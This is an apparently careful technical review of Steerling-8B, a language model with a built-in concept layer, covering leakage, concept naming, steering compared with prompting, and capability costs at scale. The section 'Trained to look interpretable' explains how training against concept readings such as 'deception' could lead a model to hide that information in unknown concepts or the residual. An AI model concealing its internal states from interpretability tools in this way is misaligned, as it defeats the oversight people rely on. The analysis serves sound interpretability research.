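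Madsen and colleagues also argue that known and unknown concepts separate more cleanly in larger models, as they did in the small models they trained. When they extended this trend to the amount of computation used for Steerling-8B, it predicted a loss of 2.16. The model did better than that, with a measured loss of 1.55 after mid-training. But they also fitted a second formula, which treats model size and amount of text separately, and it predicted a loss of 0.62, much better than Steerling-8B achieved. The second formula explained 94% of the variation among the small fill-in-the-blanks models, compared with 75% for the first. It seems fairly clear that separation improves with scale, but not how much it improves at eight billion parameters.

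### Trained to look interpretable

When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a forum commenter objected that training on concept labels could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The commenter described the concept layer as basically a sparse autoencoder with an extra loss that aligns it with labels. They called this an example of the "most forbidden technique", which means training a model on the readings of the tools used to inspect it. A model trained this way could learn to produce the readings people want while what they were looking for continues elsewhere inside it.

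The first part of this objection describes a real possibility. Under the identity above, the activations could match every label perfectly while the output layer received the same hidden state as it would without any concepts. Madsen and colleagues warn that the residual could leave the breakdown "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They answer that the concept layer, unlike a sparse autoencoder fitted to a finished model, is part of the model throughout training. Residual dropout makes the model predict words from its concepts, the reconstruction loss shrinks the residual, and the concept contribution shows whether this worked.

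I find no flaw in that answer as a reply to the claim that the concepts do nothing.

 It is less convincing for the named concepts in particular, because the concept contribution doesn't separate them from the unnamed ones.

The comparison with the "most forbidden technique" fits less well. That technique is dangerous when training penalises a reading such as "deception", because training can then lower the reading without making the model more honest. Steerling-8B's labels describe existing text, and none of its losses rewards a low reading for bad behaviour, so training puts little pressure on the model to hide anything from its concept layer.

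This could change in later versions. Madsen and colleagues mention, as possible future work, rewarding a model for the concepts it uses as well as for what it writes. If developers penalised a model whenever "deception" was active, it could avoid the penalty by carrying the same information in an unknown concept or in the residual. The named concept would become a less reliable warning sign the more they trained on it.

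### Leakage

Leakage can undermine the second premise even if predictions depend on a named concept. Madsen and colleagues take the term "leakage" from Mahinpei and colleagues (2021).

Training could produce the leaky "sports" variable in the following way. Suppose the model reads reports of a men's match and a women's match, both labelled "sports", and has to choose between "he" and "she" in each without help from the residual. The "sports" concept adds ten times its activation to the logit of "he", and other concepts add 8 to the logit of "she" in both reports.

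| | Men's match | Women's match |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "sports" without leakage | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Logits of "he" and "she" | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |
| Activation of "sports" with leakage | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Logits of "he" and "she" | 9 and 8 | 7 and 8 |

Without leakage, the model can only guess, and its language loss is 0.69 per pronoun. With leakage, it gives the right pronoun a probability of 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. The concept loss rises only from 0.22 to 0.23, because both activations still indicate that the text is probably about sport. In Steerling-8B, this increase would be even smaller, because the concept loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts.

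A person who looks at the concept layer correctly sees that "sports" is active in both reports, but has no reason to suspect that the difference between activations of 0.9 and 0.7 determines the pronoun. They might also check Steerling-8B's labels for references to demographic groups and find nothing unusual about gender. If they then lowered "sports" from 0.9 to 0.7 to make the first report less about sports, the model would also change the players from men to women.

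The language loss can reward leakage only when it depends on the concepts, which is mainly when the residual is missing. The first two premises therefore conflict. Dropping the residual more often makes predictions depend more on the concepts, but it also increases the training pressure to encode extra information in them. This pressure probably affects mainly the known concepts, because Madsen and colleagues block the language loss from updating the unknown ones.

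None of the four tracked measures would reliably reveal the problem. In the example, the concept loss barely changes, and the concept contribution might even improve because "sports" now also helps to choose pronouns. The independence loss compares the whole known part with the whole unknown part, so it can't detect gender information in the wrong known concept. It might also make the leak harder to notice, because it discourages the unknown concepts from carrying the same information. Known concept alignment looks only at the tokens that each concept favours most.

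Researchers could test for leakage by taking many texts labelled "sports" and trying to predict from the activation alone whether each is about men or women. If the activation carried only its named meaning, and the men's and women's texts were equally about sport, these predictions should be no better than chance. In the example, a cut-off of 0.8 would get every text right. Researchers could also round each activation to 0 or 1 and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In the example, rounding removes the hidden information, and the model writes "he" in both reports. Rounding also removes legitimate information about how strongly a text is about sport, so a drop in performance would be a reason to look further but not proof of leakage.

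The contributions assigned to named concepts can also be misleading without any leakage. The Atlas library contains many related concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say that some overlap is unavoidable. Suppose that "court rulings" and "legal proceedings" are always active together and add a combined 2.8 to "verdict". The split could be 2.8 and 0, 1.4 and 1.4, or 5.0 and −2.2, and the predictions would be identical. Madsen and colleagues argue that their fixed list of concepts makes explanations comparable between training runs, but the list fixes only the names and the arithmetic, not how much credit each overlapping concept gets. For closely related concepts, the combined contribution is probably more trustworthy than the individual ones.

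### Whether the names fit the variables

The main evidence for the interpretation condition is the study in which people judged Atlas's names. They found a clearly recognisable concept in 55% of cases when shown lists of characteristic words, and they rated Atlas's names above names written by people.

Madsen and colleagues report that another 27% of responses were borderline, and that the participants agreed unanimously on whether a list was coherent for only 53% of the concepts. Atlas's names beat the human ones by about half a point when the words were fairly coherent but by only 0.2 points when they weren't. This suggests that the names describe a real pattern in the words, since names that merely sounded good should have kept their advantage on incoherent lists. Mistral had written its names from 50 to 100 tags, while the participants saw only the word lists, so the comparison is a weaker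 test of whether Mistral names concepts better than people do. It is a stricter check on the names themselves, however, because they had to fit word lists they weren't based on.

The larger problem is that the study tested names for labelled text, not for the model's variables, so its result would have been the same even if every variable in Steerling-8B had been random.

Known concept alignment comes closer to testing the variables themselves. For a random sample of concepts, a program lists the tokens each concept's embedding favours most. Mistral then rates how well these tokens fit the concept's name and description. A 3 means some tokens are relevant but many are off-topic, and a 4 means most are relevant. The average rating was 3.73 after pretraining, 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after instruction tuning.

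No loss directly trained the embeddings to favour related tokens during pretraining. Madsen and colleagues point this out, and it would make these scores more impressive, but they also added short phases during mid-training that rewarded the model for producing a concept's characteristic words when that concept was injected. These phases barely changed the average score, so most of the alignment does seem to come from pretraining.

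The scores would be easier to interpret with a baseline. Mistral named most of the concepts and also judged the tokens, and a lenient judge might rate any list of vaguely related words fairly highly. In the human study, people rated names taken from different but similar concepts between 2.1 and 2.7 points on average. Showing Mistral each concept's tokens with another concept's name would show how much its ratings drop when the name is wrong.

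The scores also depend on how long training relies on the true labels. In a test with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the version that kept using them half the time reached an alignment score of about 3.7, while one that stopped using them early in training stayed near 2.6. Both versions predicted text about equally well, so wrong concept names can't be detected from how well a model predicts text.

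## Whether editing a concept changes what the model writes

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that editing a concept changes the model's behaviour as intended and changes little else. A person can edit a concept in Steerling-8B in two places. One is the last step before the logits, where the effect of changing the concept's value can be calculated in advance with simple arithmetic. The other is the earlier layers, where the person adds the concept's direction to the hidden states and must run the model to find out the effect. Guide Labs uses this second kind of edit when it wants the model to write about something new, and its tests measure that kind.

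### Editing the last step

In the jury example, "court rulings" adds 2.8 to the logit of "verdict" and 2.0 to that of "result". Setting the concept to zero while holding the residual fixed lowers the two logits from 5.0 and 4.0 to 2.2 and 2.0. If these were the only candidates, the probability of "verdict" would drop from 73% to 55%. In the Guide Labs post *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) calls this a bottleneck intervention and presents it as a way to remove a concept.

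The edit changes the logits exactly as the arithmetic predicts, but "verdict" is still the more likely word because the unknown concept also raises its logit. A predictable change in the logits may therefore leave the text unchanged.

Introducing a concept this way is harder. Suppose the model is writing a recipe and a person raises "court rulings" from 0 to 1, its highest value. This adds 3.5 to the logit of "verdict" at every blank, even where the grammar requires "of" or a comma, because the concept's effect on each word doesn't depend on the sentence. The earlier layers do use the sentence as context, which is probably why Guide Labs steers there.

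### Adding a direction to earlier layers

The program first divides the concept's embedding, K_c, by its length to get a direction, e_c. For "court rulings", the embedding (1.5, 0.5) becomes (0.95, 0.32). At every blank, and at every layer from a chosen starting layer onwards, it then changes the hidden state to

h + γ × e_c,

where γ is the strength. If the starting layer were the 23rd of Steerling-8B's 32, the program would add the direction ten times, and each layer would also process what the previous ones had passed on. Words that the model has already written get no injection, so the intervention weakens as a block fills up. Nguyen says that this helps to preserve the quality of the text.

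The same strength can have a large effect for one concept and a small one for another, because some directions line up with the output layer better. Madsen and colleagues therefore set the strength separately for each concept, using

γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y),

where W_y is the stored list for token y and τ is a target that they choose once for all concepts. The bottom of the fraction is the largest amount that the direction can add to any token's logit. With only the two words in the jury example, this is 2.2, for "verdict". A target of 4.4 then gives a strength of 2. A concept whose direction adds at most 0.55 to any logit would get a strength of 8.

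This makes it possible to steer thousands of concepts without tuning each one by hand, but the formula describes adding the direction once, just before the output layer. When the program adds it earlier and repeatedly, other layers can strengthen it, change it into something else or cancel it, so a target of 4.4 doesn't mean that the logit of "verdict" will rise by 4.4. The formula also matches concepts only by the token each one affects most. A concept that favours one word can therefore get the same strength as one that favours 200 words equally, although the second would probably change the text much more.

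To steer towards several concepts at once, the program adds their embeddings and then divides the sum by its length. A concept with a long embedding can therefore dominate the result. If two embeddings are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the longer embedding and 0.32 with the shorter one.

The breakdown exactly predicts the effect of a change to the last step, so that edit meets Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition. An injection into earlier layers doesn't meet it, because a person can break down the new logits only afterwards, which explains what happened but doesn't predict it. Madsen and colleagues describe steering as "a closed-form edit", meaning that a formula gives the result directly. That description fits the bottleneck intervention but not the method they tested.

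They also argue that their directions should steer better than directions extracted from an ordinary model, because each embedding is a parameter that Steerling-8B uses. The concept layer does use the embedding, but the layers before it do not, so they may not respond to it.

### Suppressing a concept without promoting other words

For suppression, Madsen and colleagues combine an injection of negative strength with a penalty on the logits. The simplest penalty would subtract a multiple of the concept's effect on each token:

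ℓ_v − s × a_v,

where a_v = e_c · W_v is the amount the direction adds to token v and s is the strength of the suppression. The trouble is that a_v is negative for some tokens, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. Suppose a concept for publishing has an effect of 2 on "publisher", 0 on "the" and −1 on "breakpoints". With a strength of 3, the logit of "publisher" falls by 6, but that of "breakpoints" rises by 3. In Madsen and colleagues' example, suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" this way promoted "problem" and "breakpoints", which have nothing to do with publishing. At high strengths, words like these can take over the text.

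The solution is to subtract only the positive effects:

ℓ_v − s × max(0, a_v).

"Publisher" still loses 6 points, and "breakpoints" does not change. This removes the most obvious side effect, but an unrelated word that happens to line up slightly with the direction also loses a little. That loss matters when the strength is large enough.

The penalty's formula contains the concept's direction but not its activation, so it lowers the same words' scores by the same amounts whether or not the concept is active. Suppressing "court rulings" would make the model less likely to write "verdict" in a trial report, and also in a sentence about the critics' verdict on a film. A bottleneck intervention is more selective because it removes only what the concept was contributing, which is nothing if the concept is inactive.

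### Steering compared with prompting

Nguyen reports an early test of steering a model by adding concepts, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. One of the prompts he demonstrates begins "Things to know before you start", which the unsteered model continued with advice on installing computer games. Mistral scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, on its quality. Steering made the model write more about the chosen concepts, raising the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, but lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with asking for the concept in the prompt, which could also make the model write about it.

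Madsen and colleagues later made that comparison on 72 randomly chosen concepts, using a late checkpoint from pretraining. For the prompting condition, they put the concept's name and description in front of the prompt. Each continuation was 128 tokens long. They combined the average concept score, c, and the average quality score, q, with the harmonic mean,

2 / (1/c + 1/q),

which is low if either score is low.

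| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting, but the text was much worse, so prompting had the better combined score. Most of the quality gap arose because prompting improved the text compared with no intervention, perhaps because a description gives a model something definite to write about. Steered text scored only 12% lower on quality than text written with no intervention, although Madsen and colleagues attribute the result to a substantial loss of quality under steering.

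The combined scores also don't show how often a single continuation did well on both concept and quality. If half the continuations scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages and the combined score would be 1, even though every continuation had failed on one measure. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each continuation and then averaged, steering scored 0.843 instead of 1.020. They don't report this figure for prompting.

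For about a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, activation stayed near zero however strongly the program injected the concept's direction. Madsen and colleagues explain that pretraining included no injections and the model had no mechanism for responding to one. The edit therefore also failed their validity condition.

These failures affect interpreting the model as well as steering it. If an injected direction reaches the concept layer without activating its concept, it ends up mostly in other concepts or the residual. It can still change what the model writes, even though the concept layer shows the concept as absent.

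### Training the model to respond

During mid-training, Guide Labs added short phases in which it injected concepts and trained the model to respond to them. Labels for whole chunks were too coarse for this, so it used about 400 million individually labeled tokens. In a chunk about a trial, for example, "verdict" might be labeled "court rulings" while "after" has no label. Guide Labs injected a concept only at blanks whose original token had that concept's label.

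One new loss, the respond loss, trains the concept layer to give the injected concept a high activation. It is the average of −log k over these blanks, where k is the concept's activation. An activation of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and 0.9 gives 0.11.

A high activation doesn't guarantee that the model will write about the concept, because the concept's embedding may favour irrelevant words. The express loss therefore rewards the model for giving a high total probability to the concept's characteristic words. If the words for "court rulings" have a total probability of 5% at a blank, the loss is 3.00. At 50%, it is 0.69. The loss depends only on the total, so the probability can be spread over "verdict", "plaintiff" and "appeal" or all on one of them. On its own, the express loss could teach the model to produce a string of legal terms, so Guide Labs kept the ordinary language loss active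 throughout.

Madsen and colleagues trained on the same 10-billion-token mixture with and without the steering phases. The combined score rose from 1.020 before mid-training to 1.088 without the steering phases and 1.189 with them, so ordinary training on better data accounted for some of the improvement.

Surprisingly, the steering phases hardly changed how strongly the text expressed the concepts. The concept score rose from 1.208 to 1.244, while quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139. The main benefit seems to have been that injections no longer made the text worse. This would make sense if most of the gain came from practising ordinary prediction during injections, but confirming that would require a run with only the language loss. There was also only one training run of each kind, so a difference of 0.1 on a two-point scale could partly be due to chance.

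Training doesn't quite match how people use steering. In training, the concept was injected only where the original word expressed it, but steering injects it at every blank, including those that will become "the" or a comma. Injecting it at some unlabelled positions during training, with only the language loss active there, might teach the model when to ignore the concept.

The final mid-trained model had a concept score of 1.247, a quality score of 1.064 and a combined score of 1.148. Individual continuations scored 0.963 on average. This is better than before mid-training but slightly worse than the short run with steering phases. Guide Labs put those phases near the start of mid-training, so the model may have lost some of the skill over the full run's 150 billion tokens. The full run also used a different data mixture, which could explain the difference instead.

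Steering may still be behind prompting, even though its score of 1.148 is close to the 1.156 for prompting. The prompting score comes from the checkpoint before mid-training, and Madsen and colleagues don't report a new one. Mid-training raised the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 17 percentage points, and a more capable model probably also makes better use of a description in its prompt.

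The comparison is even less certain for the instruction-following version, which most people would want to use. Its training left out both steering losses, and Madsen and colleagues don't report a steering score for it. Training the model to follow instructions should make prompting more effective, but it could also weaken steering if the model loses its ability to respond to injections.

### Steering ordinary models

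Researchers can extract concept directions from ordinary models, which don't have them built in. The simplest method is to average the hidden states for texts that express a concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes this method, called difference in means, and four others. A built-in concept layer is worth having for steering only if it works better than methods like these, or than a prompt.

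*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of methods on 500 concepts, using two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 that were trained to follow instructions, with two and nine billion parameters. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that expressed each concept, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary responses for contrast. The methods that needed examples learned from these responses.

For the steering test, Gemma had to answer ordinary user requests while expressing an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half the requests and reported its score on the other half. They also tested most of the methods on detecting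 the concepts in text. The table shows averages over both models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
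| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best way to steer. A method that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for adding them to the text. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, instead of relying on the feature's name, greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. In Sun and colleagues' models, the concepts were accurate with or without adversarial training but controlled the text well only with it.

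ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did much better than the other extracted directions. It learns a single direction that detects the concept and, when added, makes the example responses more likely. Steerling-8B's steering phases follow a similar idea, with the respond loss for detection and the express loss for the output. But ReFT-r1 needed only 144 examples per concept and no changes to Gemma. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training a direction for steering, which doesn't require building in the concept layer from the start.

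Sparse autoencoders may have done badly partly because their features were poorly named. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the names they used tended to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name the features, and found that autoencoders then came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark, though LoRA was well behind prompting in Wu and colleagues' results. Their result supports the designers' view that reliable names matter, but it also shows that researchers can improve the names after training.

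The scores for Gemma can't be compared directly with Steerling-8B's. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, and the steered model writes a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Wu and colleagues' test would give it 2 for the concept and 2 for fluency but 0 for relevance, so its overall score would be 0. Madsen and colleagues scored only two qualities, and their model had to continue a fixed prompt rather than carry out a request, so it could change the subject much more freely. They also used simpler steering prompts, with each concept's name and description unchanged, whereas Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept.

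Steerling-8B's prompting score is missing, and the old figure could be well out of date if prompting improves as a model gets more capable through training. Prompting did improve with model size in Gemma, scoring about 0.71 with the smaller model and 1.07 with the larger one, while ReFT-r1 did slightly worse with the larger model.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) learns directions from more flexible detectors, using an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine. The algorithm fits a formula, which can be nonlinear, to predict from a hidden state whether a concept is present. For each example, it computes the gradient, which is how much the prediction would change with a small change in each number of the hidden state. It then multiplies every pair of entries in the gradient and averages these products over the examples. The averages show which directions in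 the hidden state the prediction depends on most. The version published in *Science* in 2026 extracted 512 concepts.

An example with one number shows why the method averages products of slopes. Suppose the concept is present when the number is −1 or 1 and absent when it is 0. The average is 0 both with and without the concept, so the difference in means is 0. A formula that squares the number separates the two cases perfectly. Its slope is −2 at −1 and 2 at 1. These slopes also average to 0, but their squares average to 4, which shows that the formula's output depends on the number.

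This could find concepts that simpler methods miss, in models that people already use. But adding the resulting direction may not control the text, because the probe in Wu and colleagues' test also detected concepts very well and still steered poorly. For a direct comparison, researchers could extract directions from Steerling-8B with several of these methods and test them against its built-in directions on the same concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the built-in directions only with prompting and with no steering.

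### Side effects and longer texts

An edit also has to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, and the tests of Steerling-8B provide little evidence on whether it does. Madsen and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks with steering turned off and found that the steering phases had barely changed the model's scores. For example, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 43.1% to 41.5%, and accuracy on MMLU from 37.0% to 38.4%. These results show that learning to respond to injections did little harm, but they don't show whether the model can still do mathematics or recall facts during an injection.

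The quality score doesn't fill this gap. Mistral is instructed to judge whether the text is fluent, coherent and easy to read, and whether it follows naturally from the prompt, so a fluent paragraph with an invented date or a faulty calculation can get full marks. In Wu and colleagues' tests, every steering method made answers less relevant to the request as the steering got stronger, so steering probably has some negative effect on Steerling-8B's output too.

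Researchers could measure it fairly easily by running the same benchmarks while steering towards or away from concepts unrelated to the questions. They could also suppress a concept and ask the model about related concepts. Someone who suppresses "court rulings", for example, might want the model to stop discussing cases but still know what a judge does. Suppression tests are particularly important for safety, but all the scores above are for adding concepts.

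Nguyen wants to combine several concepts partly for use in conversations with many turns, but the version of Steerling-8B in his demonstrations had not yet learned to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues' 128-token continuations cover only two of the model's 64-token blocks, and Wu and colleagues used the same maximum length. In a long conversation, the program has to inject the concept again in every new block, while the user's messages may lead the text away from it. Steering may also have an effect after the person turns it off. If the model has written several paragraphs about court rulings, they become part of its input, and it may stay on that subject. Scoring every turn of a long conversation, including some after the steering stops, would show whether either problem occurs.

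## What the concept layer costs in ability

Researchers have long expected interpretable models to be less capable. If a model has to work through concepts that people recognise, it can't use other ways of reaching the answer, some of which might be better. A constant loss of ability could be tolerable, but a loss that grew with model size would make the design least attractive for the most capable systems, which people most want to understand.

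Ismail and colleagues based their claim of a "fixed tax" on pairs of models at three sizes, where one model in each pair had a concept layer and the other didn't. Some pairs generated text from left to right and others filled in blanks. The two models in each pair had similar average accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training. But the concept layer was added to the same underlying network, so the model with it had more parameters and used more computation per token. Madsen and colleagues later ran a larger study that accounts for this extra computation.

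### Comparing models at equal computation

A training budget can go towards a larger model or more text. Very small models can't learn much from the text, and very large ones use up the budget before they have been trained on enough of it. Madsen and colleagues trained models of four to six sizes at each of four budgets, fitted a U-shaped curve to the losses at each budget, and took the curve's lowest point as the best loss for that budget. They did this for models that generate text from left to right and for models that fill in blanks, each with and without the concept layer.

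They then fitted the formula

L = a × C^α

to the best losses, where C is the amount of computation and the exponent, α, shows how quickly more computation lowers the loss. With an exponent of −0.060, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.060, or 0.87, which is a drop of 13%. If the exponent were the same with and without concepts, the concept layer would raise the loss by the same percentage at every budget.

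A second formula separates the number of parameters, P, from the number of training tokens, D:

L = L∞ + A/P^b + B/D^c.

A, B, b and c are fitted numbers. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. It is above zero because text is never entirely predictable. For example, even a perfect model couldn't be sure which word comes after "The jury".

| Family | Exponent (90% interval) | Irreducible loss (90% interval) |
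|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left to right, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Filling in blanks | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Filling in blanks, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In both pairs, the loss falls faster with concepts than without, and the intervals for the exponents don't overlap. Taken literally, this means the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Based on the irreducible losses, the ordinary left-to-right model would have a perplexity of about 6.4 with unlimited resources, and the one with concepts about 3.3. It would be very strange for a restriction to improve a model that much.

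### Why small models suffer most

Madsen and colleagues give a more plausible explanation, that the concept list is the same length in every model. The smallest network has 9.2 million parameters, and its concept layer adds 74 million, or 89% of the total. The largest network in the study is about 620 times as big, but its concept layer is only about four times as big and makes up 5% of the total. In Steerling-8B, the share is 4%.

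The concept layer's share of the computation falls similarly, from about two-thirds in the smallest model to 3% in Steerling-8B, by Madsen and colleagues' formula for computation per token. A small concept model therefore devotes most of its computation to 135,000 concepts that it is too small to use well. This disadvantage shrinks as the model grows, so its loss falls unusually fast.

This makes it hard to tell what happens once the handicap has gone. The remaining loss of ability could be constant, or it could grow slowly while the shrinking handicap hides the growth. The fitted exponents combine both effects, so they don't show which is happening.

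### Is the offset small and fixed?

Guide Labs gives two incompatible descriptions of the result. The technical report says that the concept layer shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount. In a summary on the company's website, Madsen and colleagues say that models with and without concepts have the same slope and a small constant gap. If the exponents differ, however, the gap changes as computation increases. The table supports the first description, although the change favours the concept models.

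Madsen and colleagues say that the compute in their study spans three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, but the amounts they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The largest ordinary models used 10²⁰ operations and the smallest concept models used 10¹⁹, so the direct comparison covers only about a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times as many as the largest concept models in the study, and has no ordinary version for comparison.

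Even a small gap in loss can take a lot of extra computation to close. If the concept layer raises the loss by 2%, and loss scales with computation with an exponent of −0.060, making up the difference would take about 39% more computation. Reporting that extra computation would therefore be more informative than calling the offset small.

The study provides good evidence that the penalty does not grow quickly with model size, at least for models of this size. If the concept layer had hurt larger models much more, the loss should have fallen more slowly with the layer than without it as the models grew. The evidence that the penalty is still the same at eight billion parameters is weaker, and for the largest commercial models that claim is little more than an extrapolation.

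The small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The formula with an irreducible loss predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, so perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted. A formula without an irreducible loss predicted 2.25. Because all the models used for the prediction had a concept layer, the result shows that the performance of such models is fairly predictable, but it doesn't show how much better an ordinary model would have been.

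### Steerling-8B against other models

The benchmark results show whether the finished model is useful, but they are a poor measure of how much ability it loses because of its concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the base model with six open models of similar size on seven tests, and the instruction-tuned version with five of those models on six tests. The table shows average scores in percent, including the base average without GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

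| Model | Computation relative to Steerling-8B | Base | Base without GSM8K | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 | not included |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |

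The six base models average 57.8%, and Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower in relative terms, close to Madsen and colleagues' figure of roughly 10%. The five instruction-tuned models average 45.4%, and Steerling-8B scores 26% lower.

Madsen and colleagues also say that the Steerling-8B base model beats models trained with comparable amounts of computation. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall, but only because of the mathematics test GSM8K, on which it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Without GSM8K, both are slightly ahead. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K before mid-training, which included a large amount of mathematics, so its lead probably has more to do with the training text than with the architecture.

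LLaDA is the most useful comparison for Steerling-8B because it also fills in blanks and used only about twice as much computation. LLaDA scores ten points higher overall, but the gap varies widely between tests. The two models are almost level on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on school science questions and physical common sense. LLaDA leads by about 20 points on MMLU (a test of broad knowledge), 26 on GSM8K and 23 on competition mathematics. If the concept layer weakened the model in general, it should have lowered the scores more evenly, so it probably isn't the main cause of the gap. Filling in blanks can't explain the gap either, because both models do it.

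### The masking problem

Part of the shortfall in knowledge comes from the pretraining schedule. Guide Labs gradually raised the typical share of blanked-out tokens from 20% to 80%, so that the model would start with easier exercises. Accuracy on MMLU peaked around the middle of the run, shortly before the typical share passed 50%, then fell by about a quarter to 29.8%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, also declined.

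Madsen and colleagues then tested the explanation by taking the model at the end of pretraining and training it on another ten billion tokens in two ways. MMLU accuracy rose to 41.6% when the share of blanks varied evenly and fell to 28.0% when it stayed around 80%. This is strong evidence that too many blanks had lowered accuracy, presumably because they left the model too little text to learn from. The full mid-training run used the even schedule and raised MMLU accuracy to 46.4%, but we don't know how much better the model would have been with that schedule from the start.

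The training text also contributed, since only a little over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code. Guide Labs noticed the weakness only at the end. After mid-training, the base model solved only 8.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval. The comparison with other models doesn't include programming tests.

The masking problem is also a reason to be cautious about the scaling study. Guide Labs had tried the schedule on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, where it seemed slightly better than the alternative. In the full run, the loss on new text levelled off while MMLU accuracy fell. Neither the small-scale trial nor the loss revealed this serious problem, and the scaling study uses loss to measure ability. Ismail and colleagues' earlier comparison used benchmarks, but not MMLU or any mathematics benchmarks.

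### Why the gap grew after instruction tuning

Steerling-8B falls further behind with instruction tuning, even when we consider only the four tests that appear in both comparisons and the same five competitors. We restrict the comparison this way because the two overall averages come from different tests, which could make the instruction-tuned model seem further behind. On the shared tests, the competitors' average rose from 42.8% to 53.5% with instruction tuning, while Steerling-8B's rose from 37.8% to 38.7%, so the gap grew from about 12% to 28% of the competitors' average.

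Some of this difference may be due to how the scores were obtained. The other models' scores come from several reports, and LLaDA's jump from 45.9% to 88.5% on science questions suggests the test format changed. Without that test, the other models still gained 8.6 points, while Steerling-8B gained only 1.8.

One possible cause of the gap is that Guide Labs, unlike LLaDA's developers, blanked out parts of users' questions during instruction tuning, so the model often had to learn an answer without seeing the whole question. Guide Labs did this to keep input attribution, which identifies the words in the prompt that mattered, reliable. Training another version with complete questions would show how much the blanking contributes to the gap. If it contributes a large part, that part comes from supporting input attribution and not from the concept layer.

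The most direct way to measure how much the concept layer reduces a model's ability would be to train an ordinary model on the same text with the same schedules and compare the two. This would be expensive at full size, since pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU hours. A pair of three-billion-parameter models, one with the concept layer and one without, would still be informative if Guide Labs tested both on knowledge, mathematics and code.

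Training a small model without the residual reduced its ability, but Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. If this is also true of other tasks, people could run the model without the residual when they want every prediction to come from concepts, though most of those concepts would still be unnamed.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

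Madsen and colleagues claim that models become easier to understand as they grow. In their small models, all four readability measures improved with more computation. They used these trends to predict the same measures for Steerling-8B after mid-training, first from computation alone and then from model size and amount of text separately.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and text | Actual |
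|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 91.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the four predictions based on the amount of computation are close, but a measure that hardly changes is easier to predict. Alignment, which rates how well the words a concept most promotes fit its name, had already reached about 3.7 in a 1.5-billion-parameter test model. Steerling-8B had about five times as many parameters and was trained on at least 40 times as much text, but scored only 3.73 after pretraining.

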